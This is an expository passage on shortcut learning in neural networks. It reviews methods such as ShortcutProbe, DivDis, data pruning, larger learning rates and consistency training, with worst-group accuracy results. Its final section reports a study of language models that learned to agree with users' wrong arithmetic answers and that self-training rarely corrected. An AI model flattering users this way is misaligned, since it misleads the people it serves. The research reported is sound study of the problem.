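*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, IJCAI 2025) describes a method for finding shortcuts in the features that a trained network extracts. The method uses images that were not used in training, with class labels but no group labels. It searches for a small set of directions in the network's internal values that lead the last layer to give the same answer for images from different classes. For example, if the network classifies both a waterbird and a landbird as "waterbird", and both images have water in the background,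 one of those directions may represent the water.

ShortcutProbe then retrains the last layer to minimise

λ × (loss on the full features) / (loss on the shortcut features alone),

where λ is a setting. The network has to predict well from everything it has extracted but badly from the suspected shortcut by itself.

The method assumes, sometimes wrongly, that features shared by images with the same prediction but different classes are spurious. In the running example, a classifier that outputs x1 predicts 1 for both 100, which has label 1, and 110, which has label 0. Both inputs have x1 = 1, so the method would treat x1 as spurious, but the target depends on x1, and the classifier is wrong on 110 because it ignores x2.

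Zheng and colleagues compared the method with others on five datasets and reported these worst-group accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.3 | 45.6 | 22.0 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 40.6 | 60.4 | 71.6 | 68.3 |
| DFR, using class labels only | 90.3 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 72.6 | 76.6 |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8 | 83.4 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 79.9 |

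All the methods except ordinary training used half of the validation set as extra training data, which alone could account for some of the improvement. The extra data matter a great deal in Waterbirds because Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the validation set, so that each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water. Any method that retrains on these photographs gets many examples of the combinations of bird and background that are rare in the training set. When Zheng and colleagues ran ShortcutProbe on the Waterbirds training data instead, it barely improved on ordinary training. With the validation photographs, simple last-layer retraining did about as well as ShortcutProbe.

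The CelebA result is more informative about the method, because the validation photographs have much the same association between hair colour and gender as the training set. ShortcutProbe beat last-layer retraining by 11 points on CelebA. Zheng and colleagues also tested it on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays where the suspected spurious features are race and gender, and found that it still helped when they replaced the directions it had learned with random ones. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the altered training objective, whether or not the method has found the actual shortcut. The gain on CheXpert came with a fall in average accuracy from 90.8% to 79.0%.

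Zheng and colleagues also chose between versions of a model without group labels, using accuracy on the worst class instead. This measure can hide a failure on a small group. Men make up less than 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training photographs, so a classifier could misclassify every blond man and still classify 94% of blond people correctly. JTT and other earlier methods that infer groups during training normally still use group labels for validation. Choosing models by worst-class accuracy instead may be part of the reason that JTT did worse than ordinary training on CelebA.

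### Pruning and larger learning rates

Data pruning deletes training examples that seem to encourage a shortcut. Deleting a row cannot rule out any completion, and may bring back one that the row had ruled out. Pruning can still help a learner that would otherwise follow the more common rows. Suppose 1,000 rows from the XOR model include 100 that contradict y = x3. Deleting 800 of the other 900 removes the association between x3 and the label, and leaves 200 rows. If we assume that at most two of 100 features are relevant, fewer than 60 balanced rows are enough to identify the target with 95% confidence. But a network may need many more rows than that to learn XOR, and pruning leaves it with fewer.

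A developer can also keep all the rows and change how the network learns from them. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that larger steps during training make networks rely more on core features. They tested this on several kinds of data, including a table similar to the running example. In that table, the label is the XOR of one set of binary features, and the XOR of a smaller set matches it in 90% of training rows. In their four partly synthetic image datasets, 2.5% or 10% of the training images contradicted the shortcut.

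Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes on the contradicting examples. A calculation with the usual logistic loss shows how this could work. Suppose a network follows x3, its score has size m, and 10% of rows contradict x3. Each common row then strengthens the network's use of x3 in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), and each rare row weakens it in proportion to 1/(1 + e^(−m)). With m = 1, weighting by each group's share of the rows gives 0.24 for the common rows and 0.07 for the rare ones, so the network's reliance on x3 grows. With m = 3, the figures are 0.04 and 0.10, so its reliance falls. The two contributions are equal at m = log 9, or about 2.2. Larger steps may carry the network past this point sooner.

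The explanation requires some training rows to contradict the shortcut. Barsbey and colleagues also assume that the core features fully determine the label and that the spurious ones are easier to learn but less reliable. In the four-row table, x3 always predicts the label correctly, so the explanation gives no reason to expect a larger learning rate to favour x1 XOR x2. If the easier feature is the core one and the exceptions are labelling errors, extra emphasis on the exceptions could do harm, as it does with JTT.

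### Training models that disagree

When several functions fit the table, a developer can train several models and postpone the choice between them. DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate", trains a network with two or more outputs, called heads, each of which must fit the labelled rows. The method also uses a separate set of unlabelled rows, which should include combinations missing from the training table, and penalises the heads when their answers on these rows depend on each other, as measured by mutual information. A person then labels a few of the rows where the heads disagree, and the developer keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

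The four-row table shows what the penalty does. Suppose the unlabelled set contains all eight combinations equally often, and one head has learned y = x3, as we would expect from the min-degree bias. The other head must fit the four labelled rows and be independent of x3 over all eight. Only one way of labelling the four missing rows makes it output 1 equally often for both values of x3, and that labelling gives x1 XOR x2. The heads now disagree on every missing row, so one correct label for any of those rows is enough to choose the target.

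The result is less certain if neither head starts with x3. Three pairs of completions fit the table and are independent over the eight rows, but only one pair contains x1 XOR x2. With either of the other pairs, the developer may select a head that matches a new label but is wrong on other rows. More labels could reveal the error, but the developer would have to train new heads to correct it.

The contents of the unlabelled set also matter. If it contains only the four familiar combinations, both heads must give the known answers, so they cannot disagree. If it contains only the four missing ones, x1 XOR x2 is always the opposite of x3, so each answer determines the other and the penalty discourages the pair of functions we want. DivDis therefore needs information about which combinations occur, as well as a few correct labels, which it uses efficiently by querying them where the candidate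 functions differ.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Developers of a new method often compare it with a few alternatives, using datasets and settings they choose themselves. Delzer and Bender cite five independent benchmark studies, including one by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, that compared many methods under the same conditions. The results were mixed, and ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the specialised methods.

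Individual results in the newer trials show the same pattern. For photographs of animals in unfamiliar surroundings, Zheng and colleagues report average accuracies of 75.9% for ordinary training, 77.6% for Group DRO, 74.3% for REx and 90.5% for ShortcutProbe. REx, like invariant risk minimisation, penalises differences between environments. In Delzer and Bender's trial, DFR raised worst-group accuracy by only half a percentage point on the asymmetric smiling task and lowered it on the symmetric hair-colour task.

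A fair comparison has to give ordinary training the same rows and the same labels for choosing a version.

### Consistency training on restaurant reviews

Developers sometimes train a language model on its own answers, for example by generating several answers to a question and training the model to give the one it is most confident in. This is a form of consistency training, which encourages a model to give similar answers when the wording of a question or how the answer is generated changes. It needs few or no human labels.

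In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested how consistency training affects a shortcut. They kept only restaurant reviews that were positive and mentioned ambiance, or negative and did not mention it. They then trained language models to rate the sentiment of these reviews from 0 to 4. In this filtered set, mentioning ambiance perfectly separates positive reviews from negative ones, just as x3 separates the labels in the four-row table. Africa and Mani measured how often a model's rating still followed this pattern on 4,279 test reviews that broke it.

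The researchers then applied five methods in which the model generates new labels and trains on them. One method, for example, chose the most confident of three answers as the label, and another prompted the model to improve its own draft. Shortcut use fell in 50% of 173 runs, and the average change for each method was less than four percentage points. Despite the paper's title, these methods neither systematically weakened nor entrenched this shortcut.

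Africa and Mani also tested models that had learned to agree with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. The models became less likely to do so in only 25% of 174 runs, which fits the paper's title.

Two further methods train a model to respond the same way to a plain prompt and to one with a misleading cue, one by comparing the model's answers and the other by comparing its internal values. Comparing answers reduced use of the ambiance shortcut by 13.2 points on average, with reductions in 14 of 20 runs. Comparing internal values increased it by 9.5 points on average, with reductions in only 6 of 20 runs. Twenty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 12% of the time, so neither result is good evidence of a consistent effect.

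Africa and Mani partly explain how shortcut use is affected by methods that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. This selection increases use of the shortcut if higher-scoring answers are more likely to follow it, reduces it if they are less likely to, and makes no difference if the score is unrelated to the shortcut. The relationship between score and shortcut was weak in most of the cases they measured across the different behaviours.

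A model's own labels also contain no independent information about the target. A model that looks for "ambiance" and one that understands the review can give the same rating to a review that follows the filter, so training on that rating does not favour either. A model that relies on the shortcut will tend to misrate a review that breaks the pattern. In the four-row table, model B would label the missing row 001 as 1. Adding the row with that label would rule out the correct target, x1 XOR x2, but not y = x3.
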